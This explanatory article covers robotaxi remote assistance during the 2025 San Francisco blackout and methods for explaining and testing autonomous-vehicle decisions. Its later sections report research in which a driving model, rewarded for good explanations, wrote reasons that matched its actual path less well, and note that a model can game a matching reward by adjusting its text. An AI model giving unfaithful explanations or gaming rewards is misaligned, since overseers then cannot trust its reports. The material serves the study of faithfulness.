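On December 20, 2025, the day of the King Air landing near Denver, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended service. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

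Waymo's software can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. But the software sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith quotes the company's explanation that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests" and a backlog, which delayed replies and added to the congestion.

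Before Waymo published its statement, Smith had suggested three possible causes. The outage might have cut the wireless link, the cars might have rejected everything the agents proposed, or the company might have managed its queue badly. The statement supports the third explanation, although it does not rule out the other two for individual cars.

Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until the one ahead has gone. To clear the jam, somebody has to treat the cars as a group and free the front one first.

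The stalled cars also exposed a weakness in SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, which does not set a minimum for how safe the stopping place must be. Smith has campaigned for such a minimum for four years. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. Pulling over can also be dangerous, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. A vehicle must therefore determine both where it can stop and whether it is safe to move there.

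### Why average workload hides the risk

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. This ratio is not alarming in itself, since most cars need no help at any given moment.

For example, if an agent takes 30 seconds to handle each request, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,500 cars send a request at the same moment, the last car waits about 11 minutes and the average car more than five. The agents would finish in under four minutes if each request took 10 seconds, and would need more than 21 minutes if each took a minute.

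These figures are not estimates of the actual delays in San Francisco, because the 1,500 cars did not all stall at once and Waymo published its staffing figure two months later. The calculation also generously assumes that every agent was free to help one city and had the right certification. Even so, such a queue would not by itself account for a 40-minute ambulance delay.

If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour on a normal day, the centre receives 50 requests a minute, which keep about 25 of the 70 agents busy. If the requests are independent of each other, more than 40 agents would rarely be busy at once, so a manager looking at these numbers would conclude that the centre had plenty of staff. A surge of 1,500 extra requests would add only about 2 percent to the total for a 24-hour day, so it would be almost invisible in a daily average.

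It is a mistake to assume that requests for help are independent. A blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help with the same problem at the same time, and a flood, an earthquake or a faulty software update could do the same. Waymo told Markey that it plans its staffing from request rates by city and time of day and from projected mileage. Such records help predict a busy Friday evening but are of little use in planning for an event that has not happened before.

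Cars can also rejoin the queue after they get an answer. Suppose each car meets another dark signal five minutes later. If no car had to wait, 1,500 cars would send 300 requests a minute. That is more than twice what the agents can handle, so the queue would never empty. Each car would wait nearly six minutes, often in the path of other traffic, for every five minutes of driving.

Reducing the number of questions makes more sense than hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the decade, which would be expensive and leave most of them idle on other days. One agent could confirm that the power is out across a district, and the system could apply that answer to every car there. The software could also stop sending optional requests when the queue grows, provided the company has tested how the cars behave without the answers. Dispatchers should stop sending more cars into the area. When planning,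 a company should look at the longest wait in a simulated outage, because a monthly average would not show it.

### When network delay matters

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. The table lists the one-way latencies that the companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and the location of their remote staff.

| Company | One-way latency | Location of staff |
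|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | Median of 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 to those abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| **May Mobility** | Usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| **Motional** | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | Nevada |
| **Nuro** | 200 milliseconds | United States |
| **Zoox** | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States |
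| **Aurora** | No figure | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| **Tesla** | No figure | Texas and California |

The figures mix medians, typical values and worst cases, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a comparable limit for remote assistance.

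The difference matters because a remote driver has to correct the steering continuously. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. A pedestrian could be that close, so Tesla's missing figure is the most important gap in the table.

The same delay is trivial when a stationary car requests help. An exchange with one of Waymo's overseas centres takes about half a second over the network, compared with 0.3 seconds for a US centre. The agent then needs several seconds to look and reply, and when many requests arrive at once, minutes may pass before anyone sees a given request. Markey's office criticises Waymo's overseas staffing partly because of latency, but the extra 0.2 seconds would have made no noticeable difference in Austin or San Francisco.

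Advice can still go out of date while the agent is thinking. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels about 67 metres in five seconds, during which a light can change or a child can step into the road. Each reply should therefore include the time of the image it refers to, and the vehicle should discard the reply if the relevant part of the scene has changed since then. Motional's software checks the surroundings again when it carries out a manoeuvre, which guards against outdated advice about obstacles.

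### How emergency workers reach a driverless car

A firefighter who finds a driverless car across the road has to decide whether to wait, go around it or move it. The decision depends on whether anyone is inside, whether the car might set off by itself, and who can move it and how soon. A shout or a wave would usually be enough with a human driver, but when there is no driver, there are four main ways to communicate.

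| Method | What has to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Signals at the scene**, such as flashing lights, flares and cones | The software recognises the signal and what it means | The car drives into the scene or stops in the way |
| **A call to the company's hotline** | Somebody answers quickly, identifies the car and can direct it | The line is busy in the same emergency that stranded the car |
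| **Driving the car by hand** | The worker can get in and switch the car to manual control | The task takes a rescuer away from the rescue |
| **A geofence**, a digital boundary around the area | The company passes the boundary on to every car | The message arrives late, or a car inside cannot get out |

The blackout showed how the hotline can fail. San Francisco officials complained that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. At a hearing in March 2026, the company told SFCTA and other agencies that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to emergency workers. A company should therefore keep some staff for the hotline alone, even while cars are waiting. An ambulance crew may be calling about the car that most urgently needs attention, and their call gets no priority if the system treats it like any other request.

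In Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable got in and drove it clear. This was probably the quickest solution, but it depends on having a spare officer who knows how to take manual control. At the March hearing, San Francisco officials argued that moving disabled robotaxis was not the city's job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too heavily on emergency workers to move them.

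Remote driving would be an alternative. Tesla says it allows this so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for an emergency worker or a company employee to arrive. Aurora deliberately left the function out of its trucks so that neither its own staff nor an intruder can steer one from a distance. Tesla's approach has an obvious advantage when a single car is in front of an ambulance. It would have helped less in the blackout, because an agent who is driving one car cannot answer questions from other cars. Remote driving also depends on a network connection that a disaster may cut.

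Emergency services also need information from the car. In January 2026, a Waymo braked but struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Waymo has a US-based Event Response Team that deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

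Companies set out procedures like these in interaction plans for police and fire departments. In *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) catalogued these plans on behalf of the Texas transport department and listed standards for them in 13 US states and the European Union. They also wrote a guide to recognising automated vehicles, which emergency workers need because they must know whose vehicle it is to find the right plan or phone number. They would not need to identify the company first if there were a common hotline and a standard way to immobilise any driverless car.

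### The July 2026 letter and the new rules

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. NHTSA (2026) had recorded vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system lacks an ability it needs, and rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases". He told developers to focus on a solution immediately and planned to meet them by the end of the month.

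Morrison was right to treat emergency scenes as a normal part of driving, since a large fleet will meet them regularly. But the letter set no performance target, such as a maximum time to clear a lane. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* notes that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation and that it was unclear how the agency would penalise a company. A human driver who obstructs an ambulance can face a fine or jail. NHTSA has issued no major safety guidance for these developers since 2017, but in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* it announced that it had started drafting some, along with national performance standards.

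States have moved faster. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new regulations that require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. California's AB 1777 covers geofences at emergency scenes and communication between companies and emergency workers. With a geofence, one message can keep a whole fleet away, so an incident commander does not have to deal with cars one at a time.

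Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a federal bill with standards for latency, the location and qualifications of remote staff, and reporting. These standards would not require a company to have enough capacity for a surge or to test whether its agents understand the questions they get. Limited capacity and misunderstood questions were the more likely weak points in San Francisco and Austin.

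Waymo told the March hearing that since the blackout it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes address the right faults, but the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per vehicle or when it would increase its capacity. Without this information, the supervisors could not judge whether the changes were enough.

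A city could test this with a drill in which the company simulates several hundred simultaneous requests for help while a fire officer calls the hotline about one car and the city issues a geofence. Observers would record how long the officer waited for an answer, when that car moved and when the last car left the area. The city should repeat the drill with the mobile network down, because the cars would then have to get out of the way without advice from remote staff.

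## Producing an explanation of a decision

After a drill like this, the fire officer may ask why one car stayed in the lane for ten minutes. The company's records may well contain the answer, but how an engineer finds it depends on how the software makes decisions. If the software follows written rules, the engineer can look up the rule it applied. This isn't possible with a neural network, because it turns camera images into driving commands using millions of learned numbers instead of written rules.

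### What people mean by "why?"

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a city bus that is letting passengers off. The law allows the car to pass, but it waits, and someone in the back seat asks why. They can see the bus, so they probably want to know why the car doesn't go round it.

The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even when they don't mention the alternative. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The foil is often what the person expected, so knowing it helps identify what surprised them. It also makes the answer shorter, because the answer only has to explain the difference between the fact and the foil. If the passenger had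 expected the car to stop further back, the answer would be about following distance instead of passing.

Miller also found that people want an explanation to include only some of the causes. The car waited because a man had walked in front of the bus, but also because the car's brakes work, the bus keeps a timetable and somebody decided how cautious the software should be. A complete list would be correct but wouldn't help the listener. People tend to choose causes that are unusual or that somebody could have changed. They also find causes more helpful than statistics, so "a man walked in front of the bus" is a better explanation than "the risk was 1 percent". When people explain something, they also adjust the explanation to what they think the listener already knows.

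Much of this research is about people explaining things to each other, so it doesn't prove that the same answers help an operator supervise a machine.

### Four families of method

Engineers have four main ways to produce an answer. One vehicle may need several of them, because different parts of its software work differently.

| Family | Input | Steps | Output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
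| **Readable rules or goals** | A log of facts, rules, goals and actions | Find the rule or goal that led to the action | The rule, or the belief and goal behind the action | Reaches back only as far as the log |
| **Planner** | The planning problem and the alternative the person has in mind | Plan again with the alternative imposed, then compare | The difference in cost, or the obstacle that rules the alternative out | Repeats any error in the planner's picture of the world |
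| **Attribution** | A trained network, one input and one output | Measure how the output responds to each part of the input | A heat map or a ranked list of influences | Shows what had influence, but not the reasoning |
| **Language model** | Camera images, and training examples with written reasons | Write a reason, then produce a path | A sentence that accompanies the action | The sentence may not be what produced the path |

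### Replaying rules and goals

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. When MYCIN prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule the program was trying to apply. An insulin pump that suspends delivery when its glucose forecast falls below 70 mg/dL could display its rule in much the same way, because a single comparison produces the decision.

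Software with explicit goals can give a fuller account. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews agents built on the belief-desire-intention model. Such an agent stores beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to), and logs them with its actions. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm searches the log for the beliefs and goals that led to it and selects some for the answer. For example, "There is a man in front of the bus" cites a belief, and "to avoid hitting anyone" cites a goal. The belief is the better answer here because the passenger can take the goal for granted.

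Some of the agents that Sado and colleagues describe produce explanations without being asked. They compare events with what their plan predicted and look for a cause when the two differ. One of them, ARTUE, infers a hidden factor that would account for the difference and then sets a new goal. This helps when events depart from the plan, but not when the machine follows its plan and the operator is surprised by what it does.

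An explanation that replays a system's logged reasoning is faithful if the log is complete, because it cites the rules that produced the action. But if a neural network supplied the belief that a man was there, the rules cannot explain why the network did so. Rules also don't include their own justification. When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN for teaching around 1980, he found that its rules left out much of the medical knowledge that made them sensible. Likewise, a log might show that a car applied the rule "wait if a pedestrian is out of sight" but not who chose the rule or on what evidence.

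### Asking a planner about the alternative

A planner is software that compares possible actions and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose the car's planner gives waiting behind the bus a penalty of 40. It calculates the penalty for passing by multiplying the probability of harming someone by 10,000. A man has just walked in front of the bus and out of view, so the planner uses a probability of 0.01.

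- Waiting costs 40.
- Passing costs 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

The car therefore waits. To explain this to someone who expected it to pass, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes adding the person's alternative to the planning problem as a constraint, here that the car must pass. The planner solves the problem again, and an engineer or a program compares the two plans. The plan that passes is worse by 60. If the lane were too narrow, no plan would satisfy the constraint, and the narrow lane would be the explanation.

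The planner can also work out what would have changed the decision. The two costs are equal when the probability is 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.004, so the car would pass at any lower estimate. It would also pass if waiting cost more than 100, or if the weight on harm were below 4,000 instead of 10,000.

All three answers are correct, and Miller's findings help to choose between them. The passenger wants to hear about the man, because he makes this bus different from others. A regulator has more reason to ask about the 10,000, which somebody at the company chose and which affects how the car behaves at every bus. A regulator might also ask whether the decision should depend on a cost at all. This planner would have the car pass a school bus with its stop arms out whenever its estimate of harm was low enough, so the car needs a rule that forbids passing in that situation.

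A planner's explanation can be faithful to its calculation and still describe a bad decision. If the camera software mistook an advertisement for a man, the explanation would be the same as if a man were there. Three seconds before the crash in Tempe, a faithful explanation of why the car kept going would have been that its software predicted no collision.

### Supplying only the missing fact

Suppose a remote assistant is watching the car and assumes that the probability of harm is 0.001. Passing then costs only 10, so the assistant expects the car to pass, mistakes the wait for a fault and may suggest a path round the bus. The message "A man walked in front of the bus and has not come out" would help, because it gives the assistant a reason to raise the estimate above 0.004, where waiting has the lower cost. The message can leave out the cost of waiting and the weight on harm, since the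 assistant already uses the same values as the planner. Telling the assistant that waiting had the lower cost would not help, because that is false on the assistant's figures.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into a search problem. Call the machine's model of the task R, the person's model H and the machine's plan π. The plan is the cheapest one in R but not in H. The machine looks for the smallest set of changes that turns H into a new model, H′, in which π is the cheapest plan:

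C(π, H′) = C*(H′)

C is the cost of a given plan and C* is the lowest cost of any plan. In the assistant's original model, C is 40 for waiting and C* is 10. After the estimate changes to 0.01, waiting still costs 40 but is now the lowest-cost plan, so C* is also 40.

Every change must bring H closer to R, which prevents the machine from inventing convenient facts. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model. The same search could then return the shortest false explanation.

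One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It has to tuck in the arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a wasted step. The shortest explanation is that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving. But if the person later learns that the robot must also crouch, and doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the body too, the plan will seem to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation avoids this by stating that the robot must crouch before moving and that tucking in its arm makes it crouch. Nothing the person learns later about the robot's model can then make the plan look wrong. The short explanation is enough for someone who has to decide whether to intervene now, but the longer one is better for training someone who will work with the robot for months.

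Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on three standard planning puzzles by deleting random facts from the simulated person's model. In one puzzle, the model lacked ten facts, and the explanation needed only one or two of them. In another, it lacked five, and the explanation needed four or all five. The search also became much slower as the number of differences between the models grew, taking 18 seconds on one problem with three differences and almost two hours with ten, so a moving car would need an approximate search.

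No people took part in these tests, and the method assumes that the machine has access to the person's model and that the person plans as well as the machine does. Neither assumption holds for a remote assistant with a few seconds to look at a street. People also may not prefer the shortest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users valued some explanations more than theoretically equivalent ones. A practical substitute is to use interviews and training sessions to find out which facts assistants usually get wrong, and to have the software supply those facts.

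### Finding what influenced a neural network

Planners and rules usually depend on neural networks to recognise what is on the road. Engineers often study these networks with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For camera images, the result is usually a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential areas appear brightest.

There are two common ways to map which parts of an image affected a network's decision. An engineer can calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The engineer can also cover one patch of the image at a time and run the network again. Suppose a network gives braking a score of 0.90 for an image of a cyclist and a bus. The score falls to 0.20 when the cyclist is covered, but only to 0.85 when the bus is covered. The map will be bright over the cyclist and dark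 over the bus.

An engineer can cover parts of an image in turn and map how much each part affected a network's decision, with bright areas for a strong effect and dark areas for a weak one. The map can expose a network that reacts to the wrong thing, such as a reflection in a shop window. But a bright area over a cyclist doesn't show how the network classified the cyclist or what movement it predicted. Covering part of an image can also produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because of the odd patch rather than the missing cyclist.

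An ordinary saliency map doesn't answer a contrastive question either. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked instead of steering around the cyclist has to measure what affected the difference between the scores for braking and steering, since the cyclist may have raised both. The engineer could also look for a small change to the scene that would have reversed the decision. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Michael Winikoff (2024) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a higher salary would have led to approval. Similarly, the engineer might learn that the car would have steered if the cyclist had been a metre closer to the kerb.

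These methods work after the fact on almost any network, without requiring a redesign. Sado and colleagues note that such explanations need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. A clear map may therefore describe the network inaccurately.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some recent driving software produces a written reason with each planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one such system in detail. The system is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces text and movement. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, and then plans about six seconds of driving.

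The model learned to write these explanations from 700,000 labelled video clips. NVIDIA's researchers had found three faults in earlier collections. Some explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some mentioned events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. To prevent this, they had labellers work in two stages:

1. The labeller watches the two seconds before the decision and notes anything that might affect it, such as a red light or a car cutting in.
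2. The labeller watches the next six seconds and identifies what the driver did, from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. The labeller then writes a reason that uses only the facts from the first stage, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) takes a similar precaution, with a model in place of the labeller. The model has to commit to a decision before it sees the actual path.

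Large models such as GPT-5 did most of the labelling for NVIDIA, and people did a small part. Neither had access to the drivers' reasons. The two stages keep hindsight out of the explanation, but the text that the model imitates is still an outsider's reconstruction of why somebody braked, and the real reason may have been different.

After the model had learned to imitate these examples, the researchers trained it further with rewards. A second model scored each explanation from 0 to 5 against the labelled one. A simple program also converted the planned path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour the text described. It gave a score of 1 if both speed and steering agreed, and 0 if either did not or if it could not interpret the text. The table shows the results for a small version of the model.

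| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Text matches path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation only** | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| **With a reward for reasoning** | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| **With rewards for reasoning and matching** | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| **With rewards for reasoning, matching and safety** | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good explanations improved the explanations but made them match the car's path less well. This is the paper's most important result for anyone who plans to rely on such explanations, because a reader who saw only the text would have thought the model had improved. The matching reward corrected the problem, although about one in six explanations from the final version still failed the check. That reward did not make the driving safer by itself, and close encounters fell substantially only when the researchers rewarded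 safe paths directly.

A match between text and path also doesn't show that the text produced the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a path planner that uses the images as well as the text. Such a planner could plan from the images alone and still agree with the explanation. The model can earn the matching reward by changing its text to suit the path, too. One test is to replace the text and see whether the path changes, as *VLADriveBench* (2026) does with Alpamayo.

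*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a stricter set of five checks as a training reward. They ask whether:

- the description of the scene fits the image
- the reason follows from the description
- the chosen manoeuvre fits the reason
- the path carries out the manoeuvre
- the path also fits what the reason implies about the car's movement

The first check matters most for safety, because an explanation and a path can agree perfectly about a pedestrian who isn't there.

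Learning to write reasons seemed to help the NVIDIA model drive. On difficult cases, its best prediction was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11 percent, compared with 17 percent for the other model. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the product line, wrongly presents the 35 percent reduction in leaving the road as a reduction in close encounters.

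The benefit may come more from training on reasons than from writing them during the drive. A model can also drive well without reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving model with 68 million parameters that outperformed Alpamayo 1.5 and the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1) in NVIDIA's simulator. KE:SAI also objects that NVIDIA has published neither the 80,000 hours of driving data behind Alpamayo 1 nor its training recipe, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn where the model's explanations come from.

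### What the later Alpamayo models add

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 (dated March in *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, 2026) can answer users' questions about a scene. In August, NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, this model also names its manoeuvre, such as "yield" or "stop", and can link its statements to places in the image. Both additions make an explanation easier to check, because a named manoeuvre is easier to compare with the path than a sentence is, and a box around a reported pedestrian lets a person see at once whether anyone is there.

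An NVIDIA benchmark shows that explaining well and driving well are separate skills. On a test of reasoning about unfamiliar road scenes, NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 without making any driving decisions.

Writing an explanation also takes time. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, including 70 milliseconds to generate about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of explanation. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a much smaller model for use inside the car, which writes an explanation "only when needed". This saves computing power in routine driving. But if the model classifies a dangerous scene as routine, it may write nothing, leaving an investigator with no stated reason for the decision that matters most.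 A developer could reduce this gap by running the recorded images through a larger model afterwards, as long as everyone understands that this explanation doesn't come from the model that made the decision.

### Explanation as a dialogue

A system's first answer is often not enough to explain its decision. Winikoff imagines an investigator who asks a self-driving car's system why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The system replies that a car was close behind and that it could not carry out another manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second part. Further questions reveal that the system prioritised avoiding the cars behind and beside it because its image software had not recognised the pedestrian as a person. The pedestrian was carrying packages that hid part of their body.

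The first reply was true, but an investigator who accepted it might have blamed the traffic. It took several more questions to find the cause that a developer could correct, which was in a different part of the software.

Winikoff proposes a design that would make such a conversation possible. The car in the example has three components: one for sensing and basic control, one that applies rules to common situations, and a planner for unusual ones. Each has its own recorder and its own explainer, which uses a method suited to that component. The investigator uses a single interface that passes each question to the right explainer and leaves out what the investigator already knows. Answers have to come in parts that the investigator can select, with links between explainers so that when the planner relied on a report from the image software, the next question goes to the image software's explainer.

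Contrastive questions, such as "why didn't you change lanes?", are the hardest for this design because they concern something that never happened. A recorder can show which component chose an action, but that doesn't answer these questions. Either developers must plan for the recorder to store the alternatives the software considered, or the explainer must run the component again to see what it would have done. Running it again takes less storage, but the answer is reliable only if the company has kept the same software version and the original inputs.

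Winikoff offers this as a design with open problems, including how to protect the recorders from tampering and what to do when no single component was responsible. If a language model conducts the conversation, the interface should show the record entry each answer comes from, and be able to reply that the record has no relevant entry.

### Should high-stakes systems be readable from the start?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes work, developers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use interpretable ones, whose workings a person can follow directly. Her main reason is that a simple explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, for example, misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person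 relying on it may not know which decisions those are.

Rudin also disputes the idea that opaque models are generally more accurate. In her best-known example, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. She criticises saliency maps too, because the map for a correct label can look almost the same as the map for an absurd one.

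Defenders of after-the-fact methods reply that Rudin's strongest examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as age. A camera image consists of millions of individually meaningless numbers, and nobody has written readable rules that recognise pedestrians as well as a neural network does. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but recognising a bird in a photograph is a much simpler task than driving through a city.

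Defenders of post-hoc explanations also argue that an imperfect explanation can be useful. If a saliency map highlights a reflection, an engineer can test whether the reflection affected the decision, even if the map is only approximate. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), observed that people also explain their decisions afterwards, perhaps by a different process from the one that made them, and that others still find those explanations useful. He warned that such explanations can mislead, but noted that a supposedly simple model can also be too large for anyone to follow. After a crash, investigators have to examine the model that was driving, even if its developers should have built a more interpretable one.

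Rudin's rule is right where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, and developers should have to show that they tried a readable one. Such a model is enough for deciding to suspend insulin when forecast glucose is below 70. Her argument also holds for choosing whether to wait or pass once the software has identified the objects on the road. It is weaker for identifying those objects, because software without a neural network would probably miss more pedestrians. Engineers can reasonably use after-the-fact methods there, but they should treat the results as leads to investigate and not as the only evidence that a decision was sound.

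One compromise is to make a neural network base its decisions on concepts that people can read. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes one such method, CW-Net from MIT and Motional, which displays concepts such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist" while the car drives. Motional's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* states that the car's final decisions depend only on these concepts, so the display is not a guess made afterwards. If this is correct, CW-Net answers much of Rudin's objection for the last step of the decision, but the network that decides whether a cyclist is close remains opaque.

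Concept-based models also have weaknesses. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) notes that the original versions need people to label the concepts by hand, and that fixed concepts deal poorly with events that unfold over time. A concept's name can also mislead, because a signal labelled "Close to Cyclist" may respond to other things that often appear near cyclists. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers call their system a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. A display that takes time to interpret suits an engineer in a test car, who can stop and investigate, better than a driver with a second or two to respond.

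## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation can be wrong about what produced a decision, or it can be accurate and still not help the person make a better decision. These faults need separate tests, one for whether the explanation matches what actually produced the decision (its faithfulness) and the other for whether people decide better with the explanation than without it.

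Suppose a car brakes because its network has reacted to a reflection in a shop window, and its language model writes "slowing for the cyclist on the right". There happens to be a cyclist there, so the supervising driver sensibly looks over and leaves more room, even though the explanation is false. An engineer who reads the same sentence learns nothing about the reflection, and the car may brake for another one on a fast road with a truck close behind.

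The insulin pump's line of code had the opposite fault. It was accurate, but a patient could easily misread it.

Asking experts whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is true or useful. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations built for a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. One patient's lunchtime dose had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the glucose reading after lunch had gone up. The first version of the explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added medical rules to the explaining software, the new version showed the combination raising the dose. Over 40 cases, the share of explanation items that specialists judged fully correct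 rose from 52.5 to 74.3 percent.

The rules changed the explanation but not the network. If the first version of the explanation was a poor estimate of what the network did, the rules may have improved it. But if the network really did lower the dose when glucose rose, the rules hid a dangerous fault. The specialists' scores cannot be used to tell which is true, because the specialists compared the explanation with medical knowledge and not with the network.

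### Changing one thing and watching the result

A faithfulness test changes the cause that an explanation names and checks whether the decision changes, as it usually should if the explanation is true. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. Given the inputs 10 and 2, a function called randomNum returned numbers from 2 to 11, but the language model Gemma-3-27B described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers' software flagged the input names "max" and "min", which suggest the ends of a range, as a possible cause. When it renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

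When a driving model writes a reason, such as "slowing for the pedestrian", before it plans a path, an engineer can change the scene and run the model again, or keep the scene and change the written reason.

| Erasing the pedestrian changes the path | Rewriting the reason changes the path | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The pedestrian mattered, and the text had a part in the decision |
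| Yes | No | The pedestrian mattered, but the text only accompanied the decision |
| No | Yes | The text steers the car, but the cause it names made no difference |
| No | No | Neither the pedestrian nor the text made a difference |

An explanation can still be true if the path stays the same. The car may have had two good reasons to slow, such as a pedestrian and a red light, and erasing the pedestrian leaves the light. The engineer should then try removing the light as well.

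An easier but weaker test is to check that the stated reason agrees with the action, as NVIDIA did when it trained Alpamayo-R1. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) classes this as a test of consistency, which reasoning written after the fact can also pass.

Tests that edit a model's reasoning also need a control. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023: asking for an answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it should not change the answer. If it does, the model is reacting to the wording. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour, so a raw count of changed decisions greatly overstated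 how much the content mattered.

### Do driving models follow their own reasons?

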